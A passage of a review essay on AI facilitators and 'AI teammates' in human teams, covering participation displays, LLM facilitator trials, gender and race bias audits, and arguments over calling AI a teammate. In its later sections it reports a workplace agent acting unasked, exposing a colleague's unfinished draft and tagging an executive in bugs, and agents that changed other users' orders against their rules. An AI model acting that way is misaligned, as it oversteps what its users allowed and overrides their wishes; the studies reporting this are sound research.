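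DiMicco and colleagues suggest that the quiet members did not believe the chart. People generally overestimated how much they had talked, and those who talked least rated the display as less accurate than those who talked most did. Someone who thinks a measurement is wrong has little reason to act on it. A talkative person can also comply alone by talking less, while a quiet person needs an opening, something worth saying and some confidence that the others will listen, none of which the chart provided.

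These results come from very few people. DiMicco and colleagues also excluded two groups as outliers, including one with a quiet member who spoke far more once the display was on. Men and women talked equally on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about gender. Decisions were no more accurate with the display. Trust did not rise between tasks in the groups that used it, though it did in the other groups.

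A later system, described by Kim, Chang and colleagues in *Meeting Mediator*, recorded interaction with wearable badges and showed the results on each person's phone. The feedback affected how much people talked over one another and how interactive the meetings were, without distracting participants. Kim and Pentland's experiment in *Understanding Effects of Feedback on Group Collaboration* found that real-time feedback also changed how long people spoke. Reviewing such tools, Duan and colleagues conclude that early displays could reduce dominance but helped quieter members only modestly. A system that scored participation like a game encouraged quiet people to speak, but sometimes made contributions less rich. Duan and colleagues found no comparable tool designed for the problems of women in male-dominated teams.

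### Trials of language-model facilitators

Unlike a bar chart, a language model can, for example, address a question to a particular person. It can do this as a facilitator, managing the discussion without posing as another student or engineer. The Institute for Student-AI Teaming (iSAT), funded by the US National Science Foundation and led by the University of Colorado Boulder, has built a facilitator for schools called the Jigsaw Interactive Agent. It supports lessons in which each pupil studies one part of a topic and then explains it to the others.

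*Piecing Together Teamwork* (Doherty, Perkof and colleagues, 2025) tested the agent in a laboratory with 145 pupils aged 12 to 17. They worked in 58 groups of two or three, combining what each had learned about a different sensor. Some groups had no support. In others, an expert on the lesson secretly wrote the agent's messages. In the rest, a small language model, Mistral 7B, drafted the messages and an expert decided which to send.

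Every ten seconds, the software classified the pupils' talk into one of four states, such as working separately or being stuck. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The experts sent fewer than half of the model's suggestions, partly because some mentioned things that were not in the lesson, such as light sensors. The trial therefore tested an AI under close human supervision.

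According to automatic measures of language, pupils with the supervised AI spoke more respectfully and did more to move the group's thinking forward than pupils in either other condition. The abstract also reports less social loafing (leaving the work to others), but the detailed results show a significant reduction only when a human expert wrote the messages. Doherty and colleagues suggest this was because the expert could see a pupil slump in a chair, while the model had only the transcript. Psychological safety did not differ between conditions, and the article does not report whether girls benefited more or less than boys.

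By the end of its first phase in 2025, iSAT had used this agent in classrooms along with a second one, the Community Builder, which gives pupils feedback on how well they keep to agreed rules for working together. The institute's lessons had reached more than 6,000 pupils, but in its fifth year a University of Colorado Boulder newsletter still listed two open questions: how the Community Builder shapes pupils' collaborative skills and whether it affects what they learn.

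Deciding when a group needs help is difficult for newer models too. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) compared the judgements of people and language models about online discussions. In some cases the models largely agreed with one another while every human judge disagreed with them. Asking several models instead of one therefore does not guarantee a sensible intervention.

The clearest success in drawing people in comes from a study of adults. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 online groups of five a hidden profile task, with ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each group had either no facilitator, a written reminder to share information, an untrained human facilitator or a GPT-4o facilitator. The AI had no information about the cities. It posted every 90 seconds, kept track of the arguments and often asked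 quiet members by name what they knew.

Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 47% with a human facilitator and 39% with none. The AI addressed someone directly in 68% of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in only 25% of theirs, which may explain the difference. The most active members contributed no more new facts than their counterparts in groups without a facilitator, so the gain probably came from people who would otherwise have added nothing. DiMicco and colleagues found the reverse with their chart.

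The additional facts did not improve the decisions. Only 23% of groups with the AI chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be chance. In 63% of the AI groups, counting the advantages and disadvantages that members had mentioned would have identified the best city, so groups often failed to use the information they had shared. The GPT-5 facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested did raise the share of correct choices, though in smaller groups and with a different task. Participants in Alsobay's experiment used colours as names, which hid most cues to gender and race. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can draw out quiet people, but not whether it can do so when colleagues expect little of them.

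An agent can also make a discussion feel more inclusive without making participation more even. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide real donations among charities in five-minute text chats. In their main comparison, 675 people each took part in one round without AI and two with different AI facilitators. Most preferred having a facilitator, and many explained that it made sure everyone was heard. That impression was wrong, because turns were no more evenly spread with a facilitator, and the three humans together wrote about 14 messages per round, compared with 15 without one. Five minutes may, however, be too short for large imbalances to develop.

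The facilitators also affected the outcome. The Global Fund for Women received a share 3.8 or 5.5 percentage points lower than in rounds without AI, depending on the facilitator. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the agents gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them in summaries. An agent that restates a quiet member's idea also steers the group's attention in this way, and it may not choose the ideas that deserve it.

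*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites both experiments as evidence that facilitators create an "illusion of inclusion" without making participation more equal. That describes the charity task well but understates what Alsobay and colleagues found, because in more of their groups, every member shared something new. One difference is that their agent was explicitly told to make sure everyone was heard.

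Users' preferences are a poor guide to which agent leaves them the most room to contribute. In another part of their research, Parisi and colleagues compared three models in a study of 204 people. Claude 4.5 Haiku posted about two messages per discussion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash posted about six. Participants wrote somewhat more with Haiku, but they liked it least of the three.

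## The case that AI brings existing bias into the team

An AI agent that chooses which quiet member to invite to speak, or whose idea to repeat in a summary, makes judgements about people based on patterns learned from human writing. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. If that text more often describes men as building and leading and women as helping, the model learns to associate women's names with helping. Developers then train the model to give answers that people rate highly, which discourages openly sexist statements but may leave the underlying association in place.

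Bias in an AI teammate may affect how team members judge each other. Expectation states theory holds that people look for clues about who is competent, and an agent provides one when it suggests that Daniel design the system and Angela tidy the slides. Choi and Nixon (2026), in *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, warn that AI teammates may reinforce inequities for people whose contributions already get less recognition. A biased model can also affect more teams than a prejudiced human chair, because it can make the same choice in every class that uses it.

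Bias can enter a team in three ways. An AI agent may assign roles or credit unequally. It may also be biased when it assesses members' work or leadership. Members may also differ in how much they use AI and in how well it answers them.

### Who gets which job

In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) tested how GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 would divide 28 students into teams. They prompted each model to act as a teaching assistant and place each student where that student could contribute most. The models had to put seven students on each of four teams: core development (which designs the system and builds its main functions), interface design, databases and quality assurance.

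The researchers invented the students, using 140 common names from seven countries, half men's and half women's. They moved the names between profiles so that each set of qualifications appeared with different names. Each model made 11,200 placements based on names alone, names and year of study, or names and a description of technical skills.

The table shows how strongly gender affected the choice between core development and interface design. Each figure is a man's odds of going to core development rather than interface design, divided by a woman's. A figure of 1 would mean gender made no difference.

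| What the model knew | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | about 8 | over 100 | about 20 |
| Name and year of study | about 5 | about 25 | about 14 |
| Name and skills, where skills suited both teams | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Skill information greatly reduced the gap but did not close it. A ratio of 2.5 is still large, because if 54% of women with certain skills went to core development, about 75% of men with the same skills would go there. The bias appeared only in choices between teams that suited a person's skills. Each skill profile suited two of the four teams, and more than 99% of placements went to one of those two. No model showed a gender difference when choosing between databases and quality assurance.

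The models tended to assign first-year students to interface design and third- and fourth-year students to core development, which suggests that they treated interface design as work for beginners. Entezami and colleagues point out that this assumption may itself be a bias. It also makes the gender pattern look less like a neutral difference in interests, because the models gave women the same job they tended to give the least experienced students.

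Two features of the experiment make its exact figures less reliable. Team sizes were fixed and the same names recurred, so the placements were not independent and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the results. The skill profiles, unlike the shorter ones, also included "he" or "she", so removing the pronouns might have reduced the remaining bias. Neither feature is likely to explain why all three models leaned the same way.

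Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Once Upon a Team*, in which three models made 3,000 simulated decisions about who should join a software team and what each person should do. Candidates' demographic details affected both choices even after the researchers accounted for expertise, and the models assigned technical and leadership roles unevenly across demographic groups.

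Some teams may include several agents, which may reinforce one another's biases. In *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions* (2024), agents with male and female names had to choose a team leader without knowing anyone's skills. They chose one of the male agents or themselves. When agents divided up tasks, they stereotyped more after talking to one another. The models were of the GPT-4 generation and played people instead of working with them, so the results are a reason to test current multi-agent teams but don't show how biased those teams are.

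These experiments all concern roles. They don't show whether an agent also credits ideas unequally when it summarises a mixed team's discussion, a question that matters more for epistemic equity.

### Models that favour women and still stereotype them

Other audits seem to find a bias towards women instead. *BiasLab* (2026) measured how ten models responded to claims that men or women make better managers, and all ten leaned towards women. They did so more by rejecting claims that men are better than by endorsing claims that women are. *BiasLab* also cites work by David Rozado in which all 22 models tested favoured candidates with female names across 70 professions.

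A model can reject a sexist claim and still sort people by stereotype when the prompt does not mention gender. Two of the models in *BiasLab* also took part in the team-placement experiment. One of them, GPT-5.2, had the strongest lean towards female managers of all ten models in *BiasLab*, but it was also the most likely to put women in interface design when it knew only their names. A lean towards female managers is therefore not enough to show that developers have corrected the old bias, or overcorrected it.

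In a 2025 article, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found that language models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still make biased associations (abstract in Lewis, 2025, *Mixed Impressions*). They compared this to people who sincerely endorse equality but show subtle prejudice. Asking an agent whether women make good engineers is therefore a poor test of how it will treat women on a team.

A model could also favour women in hiring and still stereotype them at work, for example by giving them the documentation to write. An agent can also stereotype people in how it addresses them. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that text written for women was more emotional, polite and focused on relationships, while text written for men was more direct and focused on getting things done. An agent that coaxes one engineer and gives another a plain technical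 argument is treating them differently, even if both find it pleasant.

### Judging people's work and leadership

An agent may also assess team members' work. A team led by Stanford researchers asked four models for feedback on 600 essays by middle-school students, then submitted each essay 12 more times with added details about the writer. According to Women in Academia Report's *Study Finds AI Models Give Girls More Praise and Less Constructive Criticism* (2026), the models gave more praise and less constructive criticism to essays described as being by girls than to those described as being by boys. A student who hears less about what is wrong with her work has less chance to improve it. If an agent showed the same bias in a technical team, a weak design by a woman could go unchallenged until a colleague found the fault.

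Leadership is harder to assess than an essay because it depends on how people interact. *Agentic men, communal women?* (Choi and Nixon, 2025) examines language models that identify leaders from what team members say. A gender skew like the one Choi found in the leadership roles ChatGPT assigned can be hard to interpret, because the men and women in a discussion may have behaved differently. A stronger test needs an independent measure of who would have led well.

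Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, used a survival exercise called Lost at Sea. They put 748 people into online groups of four, each with two men and two people who were not men. In 88 groups, members could see one another's chosen names, avatars and pronouns. In the other 99, everyone had a gender-neutral animal name such as "Bear". After a discussion, members rated how much they wanted to lead, and the group elected one of the two with the highest ratings. The leader's score on a survival task determined the group's reward. Because everyone also did the task alone, the researchers knew who the best leader would have been.

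Men and the other participants did equally well on the task, but groups that could see gender elected a man 65% of the time, significantly more than half. When animal names hid members' gender, the share was 55%, which is compatible with no bias. The ten-point difference is less certain, with a p-value of about 0.15 in a simple comparison. In groups that could see gender, the elected leader scored 14.5% lower on average than the best performer. When the best performer wasn't elected, it was because they had not wanted to lead or because the others had passed them over. Hiding identities mainly made groups less likely to pass over the best performer.

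The researchers then used three small models from early 2025 to simulate the same people. Each simulated member received one participant's personal details and survey answers, along with what the real group had said, then nominated and voted as that person might. In another version, based on the groups with animal names, the researchers gave the model no personal details. The table shows how often each kind of group elected a man.

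| Who voted | Gender visible | Gender of others hidden | No personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 65% | 55% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 59% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 57% | 73% | 52% |

Qian and colleagues call Gemini and GPT "mirrors" because they tended to pick the same leader as the human group when gender was visible. Gemini did so 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and it reproduced the humans' failure to choose the best person. GPT fits the label less well because it elected men only half the time. They call Claude a "mask". It seldom matched the humans' choice, but its leaders scored only about 2% below the best member of their simulated groups.

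Whether masking is good depends on the model's purpose. A faithful simulation of human teams has to include their bias. Suppose a university uses simulated students to test whether anonymous names would help its project teams choose better leaders. If the simulated students lack the prejudice of real ones, the test will show no problem, and the university may drop a measure that would have helped. But a model that advises a real team is more useful if it picks the ablest person instead of repeating the team's biased choice.

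Claude's fairness in this experiment is less impressive than it first appears, however, because electing one of the best performers is much easier when several members tie for first place. The simulated members also did the survival task, and at least one man and one other member tied for the best score in 93% of Claude's groups with gender visible, compared with 36% of the human groups.

The share of men Claude elected rose to 73% when gender was hidden. Qian and colleagues suggest that Claude corrects for bias when it can see who is a woman, and otherwise relies on signs of confidence that are more common in men's talk. But each simulated member was still told the gender of the person it was playing, and those playing men were more eager to lead. When the researchers removed that information and kept the same discussions, Claude elected men only 52% of the time. Much of the skew therefore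 seems to come from how the model acted out male and female characters. A real AI teammate doesn't play a male or female character, so the version without personal details is the closest to its situation. In that version, none of the models strongly favoured men.

### Unequal use and unequal answers

Even an impartial agent could widen gaps in a team if some members use it more or benefit more from it. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis et al., 2024) combined 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people and found that women used generative AI less than men in nearly every region, sector and occupation. The overall gap has since narrowed or closed. Among ChatGPT users whose names indicated a gender, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Among UK students, use of any kind of AI rose from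 66% in 2024 to 92% in 2025, so a large gap in who uses it at all is unlikely.

These figures do not rule out a gap in technical work. Oguz Acar and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, described a large technology company where 41% of software engineers had tried a new coding assistant after a year, but only 31% of the women had. They also had 1,026 engineers evaluate the same code. Engineers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was 13% for female authors and 6% for male authors. If women expect to lose more credit for using AI, avoiding it may be reasonable, and training in how to write prompts will not change that.

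An AI teammate in a shared chat could reduce this problem because everyone can address it and see its answers. It also removes the advantage that the student at the laptop had in Zercher's experiment, but colleagues can see each person's requests and may judge them.

Equal access to AI does not guarantee equally good answers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that prompts written in a style that research associates with women received shorter, simpler, less formal and easier-to-read answers than prompts in a style associated with men. Some people would prefer such an answer, and a man who writes in the same style would get it too. But someone who needs a detailed technical argument to present to a sceptical team is worse off with a thin answer, and may not realise that different wording would have produced a fuller one.

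### Race, disability and working in a second language

Research on these groups is sparser, and little of it involves technical teams. The placement experiment by Entezami and colleagues used names from India, China, South Korea, Vietnam, Nepal, Nigeria and the United States. When the models had only names, they were more likely to put students with Nigerian names in quality assurance, and those with South Korean names in interface design, than students with Chinese names. Adding skill information removed most of these differences, but GPT-4.1 was still much less likely to choose core development over quality assurance for students with Nigerian names than for those with Chinese names and the same skills. The researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so isolated results like this one could be due to chance. Nationality is also only a rough guide to how a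 model would treat, for example, Black American students.

Racial bias does not always favor White people. In *Name of Thrones* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2025), a model estimated students' academic competence, future wages and leadership potential from their names, and it ranked East Asian names above White ones. The researchers warn that some groups may suffer from inflated expectations while others face structural disadvantages. If an agent on a team assumes a student is good at mathematics, she may find it harder to admit confusion, or the agent may assign her calculations when she wanted to lead.

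The essay experiment also examined race. Education Week (2026) reports that models more often told writers described as students of colour to "polish" their work. Feedback for Asian students emphasised responsibility and respect, and feedback for Latino students was written as if their English was limited. The Learning Agency's *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* explains that writers were also described as having a learning disability or as English learners. The method identifies words unusually common in feedback for one group, so it can reveal a stereotype but not whether students learned less as a result. Comments on a school essay may also differ from an agent's response to an engineer's design.

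Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss bias against a combination of characteristics. An agent might treat White women and Black men fairly but still portray Black women as assistants, and a test that averaged over race or gender could overlook this. To test for such bias, Wan and Chang's *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* introduces a benchmark that measures how far models describe people as taking charge rather than helping, by gender, by race and by the two together.

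The evidence does not yet show whether AI teammates help or harm disabled people and people working in a second language, though both outcomes are plausible for each group. An agent can rephrase a hurried explanation for someone still learning the language, but it may treat imperfect grammar as a sign of weak reasoning. An agent might also move the discussion on before someone who types slowly because of a disability can answer.

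### Attempts to reduce the bias

Hiding names is the simplest remedy. In Lost at Sea, it made human groups less likely to pass over their best performer, though men were still keener to lead. However, Qian and colleagues cite research in which anonymous job applications reduced the hiring of minority candidates, because employers could no longer see context that might have countered their negative assumptions. People's writing may also reveal who they are even when their names are hidden. Agents that hear and see their teammates get more clues, which is why Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice, Whose Avatar?*, tested ten models by varying the gender of voices and avatars separately. In text chat, a program can at least replace names with neutral labels before the agent reads the messages and restore them afterwards, so that the agent can still credit ideas to the right person.

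Giving the model information about skills has better support, at least for assigning roles. It reduced GPT-5.2's preference for putting men in core development from a ratio of over 100 to 2.8. But the improvement depends on the quality of the information. If an instructor asks students to rate themselves and women describe equal skills more modestly, the agent will receive biased ratings that look like evidence. Test results or examples of past work are safer. When several people are equally suited to a job, the instructor can ask what they want to learn, or draw lots, instead of letting the model decide.

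Whatever remedy the team adopts, it can check an agent for bias by swapping names. The tester stores a request, changes only the name and pronouns, runs both versions many times and compares the answers. No one has to decide what the right answer is, because people who differ only in name and gender should receive the same treatment. A human chair can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun a meeting with only those details changed. But the check covers only the characteristics that the tester thought to vary. If the model gave less detailed answers to politely written requests, swapping Angela for Daniel would not reveal it, because both versions would be equally polite.

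Changing the model itself is more ambitious, and the results are mixed. In the 2024 experiment with several agents, training on human preferences did not remove their implicit bias. More targeted training may do better. *Exploring Fairness and Explainability in LLM-Generated Support for Online Learning Discussion Forums* compared models trained on students' forum posts with models trained on a "counterfactual" version of the same posts, with the gender cues altered. Training on the counterfactual posts made the emotional tone of replies more even across genders. This is a modest improvement, since an agent can be equally warm to everyone and still recommend men for the technical work.

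Corrections for bias can also be uneven. Entezami and colleagues used two image generators to illustrate software engineering lectures. Women made up 48% of the figures in GPT Image 2's pictures of people programming together, but all 64 of its pictures of someone programming alone showed a man. Developers may have worked on the diversity of groups, where an imbalance is easy to see, and done less about how the model depicts a programmer by default.

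Human review, the easiest remedy for organisations to adopt, is poorly suited to this kind of bias. When a student is qualified for two teams, either placement looks sensible, so an instructor who checks one student at a time has no reason to object. Reviewers may also adopt the model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applicants with and without simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or the AI was unbiased. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

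It is less clear whether biased models change how people treat women and men. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) calls for experiments that compare people exposed to different models with people who have no AI. Until those experiments are done, an instructor who uses AI to form teams can learn more by reviewing a whole term's placements by gender than by approving each placement as it arrives.

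## The case against treating AI as a team member

People who object to the term "AI teammate" can accept that AI improves proposals or draws out quiet people. Some think the term misdescribes software. Others think a teammate is the wrong goal, and that even if engineers could build an agent that behaved like a colleague, they should build something that people plainly control.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement over treating AI as a teammate to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined computers joining people in making decisions, while Douglas Engelbart wanted systems that would strengthen human thinking under human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, the most vocal heir to Engelbart's view, wants designers to build "supertools" rather than teammates.

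In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that teamwork is inherently human, so machines and animals can assist a team but never belong to it. Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021), in *There is No "AI" in Teams*, reject this as circular because it defines teammates as human and then concludes that an AI cannot be one. They are right, but the arguments from responsibility, stakes, trust and attention do not depend on how "teammate" is defined.

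### Responsibility and credit

When an engineer approves a beam that later cracks, her colleagues can demand an explanation and her employer can discipline her. Knowing this gives her a reason to check the beam before approving it. An AI agent can generate an explanation, and someone can switch it off, but it has no licence, career or reputation to lose. If a team gives an agent a share of the work as if it were a member, no one may be accountable for that share.

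Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the other member is an AI than when it is a person. In four experiments with about 1,800 people, participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants who imagined themselves in the team rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a person. The gap was wider in an experiment where participants judged somebody else (66 against 51 for a serious mistake). Participants saw the AI as less free to choose its actions, which left the human as the one who could have acted differently.

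The mistakes were imagined, the participants had nothing at stake, and the researchers did not preregister the experiments, but the effect appeared in all four. It suggests that calling an AI a teammate does not free people from responsibility. The danger is more that a person may take the blame for an error she had no real chance to catch. The experiments had only one human per team, so they don't show how several people would share the blame. Expectation states theory predicts that colleagues would judge a low-status member more harshly.

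Credit is another problem, because an agent gains nothing from it and people can lose it. Engineers in Acar's experiment thought less of a programmer who they believed had used AI, especially if the programmer was a woman. An agent may also repeat a member's suggestion in tidier words and appear to be its source. A team can guard against both problems by recording who proposed an idea, what the agent added and who checked the result. The record has to mention the agent so that people can trace its errors, but the team can do this without making the agent a member.

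### Stakes, trust and attention

Groom and Nass also argued that trust between teammates requires both to understand that they will suffer if it breaks down. Carter-Browne and colleagues reply that trust has two parts. They concede that an AI cannot trust emotionally, but argue that it can estimate how competent and reliable a colleague is. They add that an AI can be vulnerable, in the sense that it cannot finish its task if a colleague fails to deliver.

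This reply shows that an AI can depend on people. A printer also depends on people, since it stops when nobody refills the paper, but it loses nothing when it does. A student whose grade depends on the project has a reason to stay late before the deadline and to admit that her circuit is faulty. An AI agent may behave the same way if its developers trained it well, but its teammates are then relying on that training rather than on a shared interest.

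Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, accept that AI lacks consciousness, intentions and any inherent understanding of goals. They still count it as a team member because it contributes to the shared result and influences how people reach it. By that standard, the simulation software that determines a bridge's design would seem to be a team member too.

Misplaced trust is a worry because people judge colleagues by rules of thumb that fail for software. Someone who can find an obscure bug usually also knows which of the team's documents are out of date, so colleagues who have seen her find bugs will trust her about the documents too. An AI agent may be excellent at finding bugs and hopeless at recognizing outdated documents. If the word "teammate" encourages people to judge the agent as they would a colleague, they will trust it with tasks it does badly.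 Carter-Browne and colleagues want the AI to identify itself as an AI and state its limits plainly, but this helps only with limits that its developers know about.

Team members also expect one another to read and answer their messages. Hiring another engineer is expensive, which keeps teams small, but Richter and Schwabe ask what will happen when a team can invite extra digital participants "for free". The humans would have more to read and no more time to read it. Someone whose colleagues already overlook her would also have to compete with software for their attention. Richter and Schwabe also cite an experiment in which people contributed less to a brainstorm when digital agents assisted them.

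### What an AI would need to work within a team

Carter, Paletz and colleagues (2026) take a more practical approach in *There is no "AI" in teams*, a handbook chapter by the same group as the 2021 report. They describe the traits and functions an AI would need to work within a human team, and they warn that current systems may not be advanced enough. Their framework covers what a team starts with, how its members interact, the shared states that develop (such as trust) and what the team produces. They treat the individual human and the individual AI separately because each brings different things to the team.

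Carter-Browne and colleagues' earlier version gives the requirements in detail. A team needs at least three members, two of them human, who interact, depend on one another and share a goal. The AI must have its own view of that goal and be able to communicate it. In their disaster-rescue example, a robotic vehicle tells its human teammates that survivors are more likely to be elsewhere than where they sent it. The AI must also tell people apart, know who is responsible for what, explain its decisions and choose between conflicting instructions. Its teammates must be able to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it.

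By this standard, a device that only responds to commands is a shared resource, so the chat tool at Procter & Gamble does not qualify as a team member. Facilitators that decide when to intervene come closer. Even so, Carter-Browne and colleagues say that the AI may object to a direct human order but should never go against it, which is an odd position for a full member. It is also unclear whose orders count in a student team with no boss.

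### Three questions in place of one

*Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, a paper presented at the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026, argues that choosing between "tool" and "teammate" conflates separate issues. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from RC Trust, the German research centre where two of the paper's ten authors work, sets out three perspectives. The functional perspective concerns what the system does and how independently. The experiential perspective concerns how people perceive and treat it. The normative perspective concerns what role it should have, including who stays accountable and how much control people keep.

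Suppose four engineering students are building a portable water-quality sensor, with an AI agent in their group chat. Functionally, the agent does much of what a fifth student might do: it follows the discussion, suggests components, maintains the parts list and posts reminders without being asked. The students experience it differently. One consults it before her classmates, another has muted it, and a third, who is new to electronics, assumes it is always right. The normative questions are whether the agent may order parts, who approves the circuit and whose grade suffers if the sensor fails. What the agent does and how the students experience it don't settle these questions. The university can grade only the students, however capable or companionable the agent is.

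Suppose the agent recommends a 5-volt probe that damages the team's 3.3-volt circuit board. The functional fault is that the agent did not compare the two datasheets, which better software could fix. The experiential fault is that the student who was new to electronics noticed the mismatch but assumed the agent was right. The normative fault is that nobody was responsible for approving the order. Each fault needs its own remedy, and debating whether the agent is a teammate might not help the students identify any of these faults.

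The BritCHI paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment. Its questions are harder to separate in a real team than in theory because the answers affect one another. For example, making a student responsible for approving every order achieves little if she sees the agent as an expert and approves whatever it suggests.

### A proactive agent in more than twenty teams

The best evidence on giving an agent a colleague's access and freedom comes from *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study of "Team Agent", which more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The researchers, who all work for Google, do not name the company. The agent had its own account and joined the teams' chats, documents and bug trackers. It could file bugs, schedule meetings and message people privately, and it often acted without being asked. Its instructions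 were to be friendly and sociable.

In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. Eleven of the people were software engineers, and the others were research scientists and managers. All 17 had used the agent for between one week and five months.

Many of the problems arose from unwritten rules. The agent treated old drafts as current and reported differences between successive versions as contradictions. One morning, developers found that it had left a mass of needless comments, which distracted them from their work. It turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because he belonged to the chat. When one colleague asked another how her poster was going, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft, which she had not wanted anyone to see.

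The agent also misread conversations, privately criticising a sarcastic joke and interrupting a productive debate to suggest a meeting. One interviewee pointed out that such a suggestion creates a social obligation, because somebody must then decline to meet a colleague who never asked to. More seriously, one interviewee described a "bystander effect" in which, once the agent replied to a request for help, people assumed the problem was being handled and said nothing, even if the reply was useless. This could do the most harm to members who already find it hard to get an answer.

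Some interviewees felt watched, as the women professionals in Duan's interviews had feared, and a few moved sensitive conversations to private chats. Such side conversations can disadvantage underrepresented members, because colleagues may not think to include them.

The agent also had successes. One engineer had shared a design document that got lost in the chat. When a technical lead asked the agent for a good design a month later, the agent found the document, and the team approved the design. In a channel of 1,500 people, the agent persuaded two people who were dominating the discussion to continue in a side thread. These are small examples of what advocates of AI for inclusion hope for.

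Qadri and colleagues conclude that neither "tool" nor "teammate" fits. A tool does not start work unasked, and a teammate has relationships and a reputation to protect. They propose treating agents as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor", with rules of its own:

- A team should agree to the agent before it arrives, and set its manner and limits.
- The agent should begin with narrow, low-risk tasks and gain freedom only as it proves reliable.
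- Software should give agents separate permissions, mark their actions clearly and make those actions easy to undo.
- An organisation should adopt a code of conduct for agents and specify who answers for what they do.

A written code of conduct may not be enough. *Worse Together* (2026) tested teams of AI agents that each represented a different user, in tasks such as placing a shared food order. The rules told agents not to change another user's items without first messaging that user's agent. Adding these rules to the instructions raised the share of cases in which teams running on Claude Opus 5 did what the users had asked from 44% to 58%, but a version with a coordinator reached 88%. In more than 90% of the cases where agents overrode another user's items, they still did so before sending any message. Restricting what an agent can change is therefore safer than asking it to hold back.

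The interviews show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. The researchers deliberately chose people with contrasting opinions, relied on what they reported, and studied one company full of technology enthusiasts. The agent's developers were among the co-authors, although they saw only anonymised quotations and the final findings. The article does not compare women's and men's experiences.

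### When design students called AI a teammate

In *To Use or to Refuse?*, Willems, Khan and colleagues (2025) let students choose AI's role. They studied a 13-week design course at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, which about 500 engineering and architecture students took in their first year. Teams of four or five tackled a problem on campus and built a working prototype. They could claim 60 Singapore dollars for AI subscriptions if they recorded when AI had served as a tool, a teammate or neither. The researchers analysed 13 of these logs, eight entries to a related competition and instructors' observations.

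When the students used AI as a tool, they mostly wanted a finished product from a limited job, such as drawing a concept or fixing code, but when they used it as a teammate, they discussed its answers and debated its criticism. One team asked a model for the strengths and weaknesses of each mechanism they were considering, argued about the answers, revised the prototype and repeated the process. Another gave the same prompt to four models and used the differences between the answers to look for errors and blind spots.

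This complicates the argument about misplaced trust, because the students who described AI as a teammate were often the ones who checked it most carefully. A different team did not treat AI as a colleague but still trusted it too much. They asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek for a parts list and bought everything on it. Several components were incompatible or too hard to use, and the students spent far more than they had planned.

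Students also sometimes refused to use AI. Some excluded it from follow-up interviews with users to preserve human nuance, and one team designed its product's appearance by hand because AI designs looked generic.

The logs came from volunteers who wanted the subscriptions, and the competition asked entrants to show AI in all three roles, so students had a reason to find an example of each. The researchers did not test whether the labels improved anyone's design. In most of the examples, the students decided when to consult the AI, so in the sense used here it was an assistant they argued with. They got much of the benefit of a critical colleague without including it in every conversation.

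### Would another word change anything?

Defenders of AI teammates can reply that people respond socially to software whatever it is called. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) cites research in which people perceived even machines without human features as social actors, a tendency that natural language strengthens. In *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025) found that how people say they regard a conversational agent often differs from how they interact with it. For example, an engineer may say that the agent is only a tool but still feel rude for ignoring its question.

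Calling an AI a teammate may also have little effect on how people see it. Hoffmann, Wollstein, Zimber and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, asked about 150 people to imagine a working day with an AI described as either a tool or a teammate. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the average rating was 28 after the tool version and 31 after the teammate version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zercher's students also saw Alex mainly as a tool, although the researchers had introduced it as part of the team.

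People in Hoffmann's study who did see the AI as a teammate felt much more cohesion with it (a correlation of 0.80), but the two questionnaires may largely measure the same attitude. Participants also only read about a workday, which is a weak substitute for experiencing one. And because the two versions they read described different behaviour as well as different roles, the study could not isolate the effect of calling the AI a teammate.

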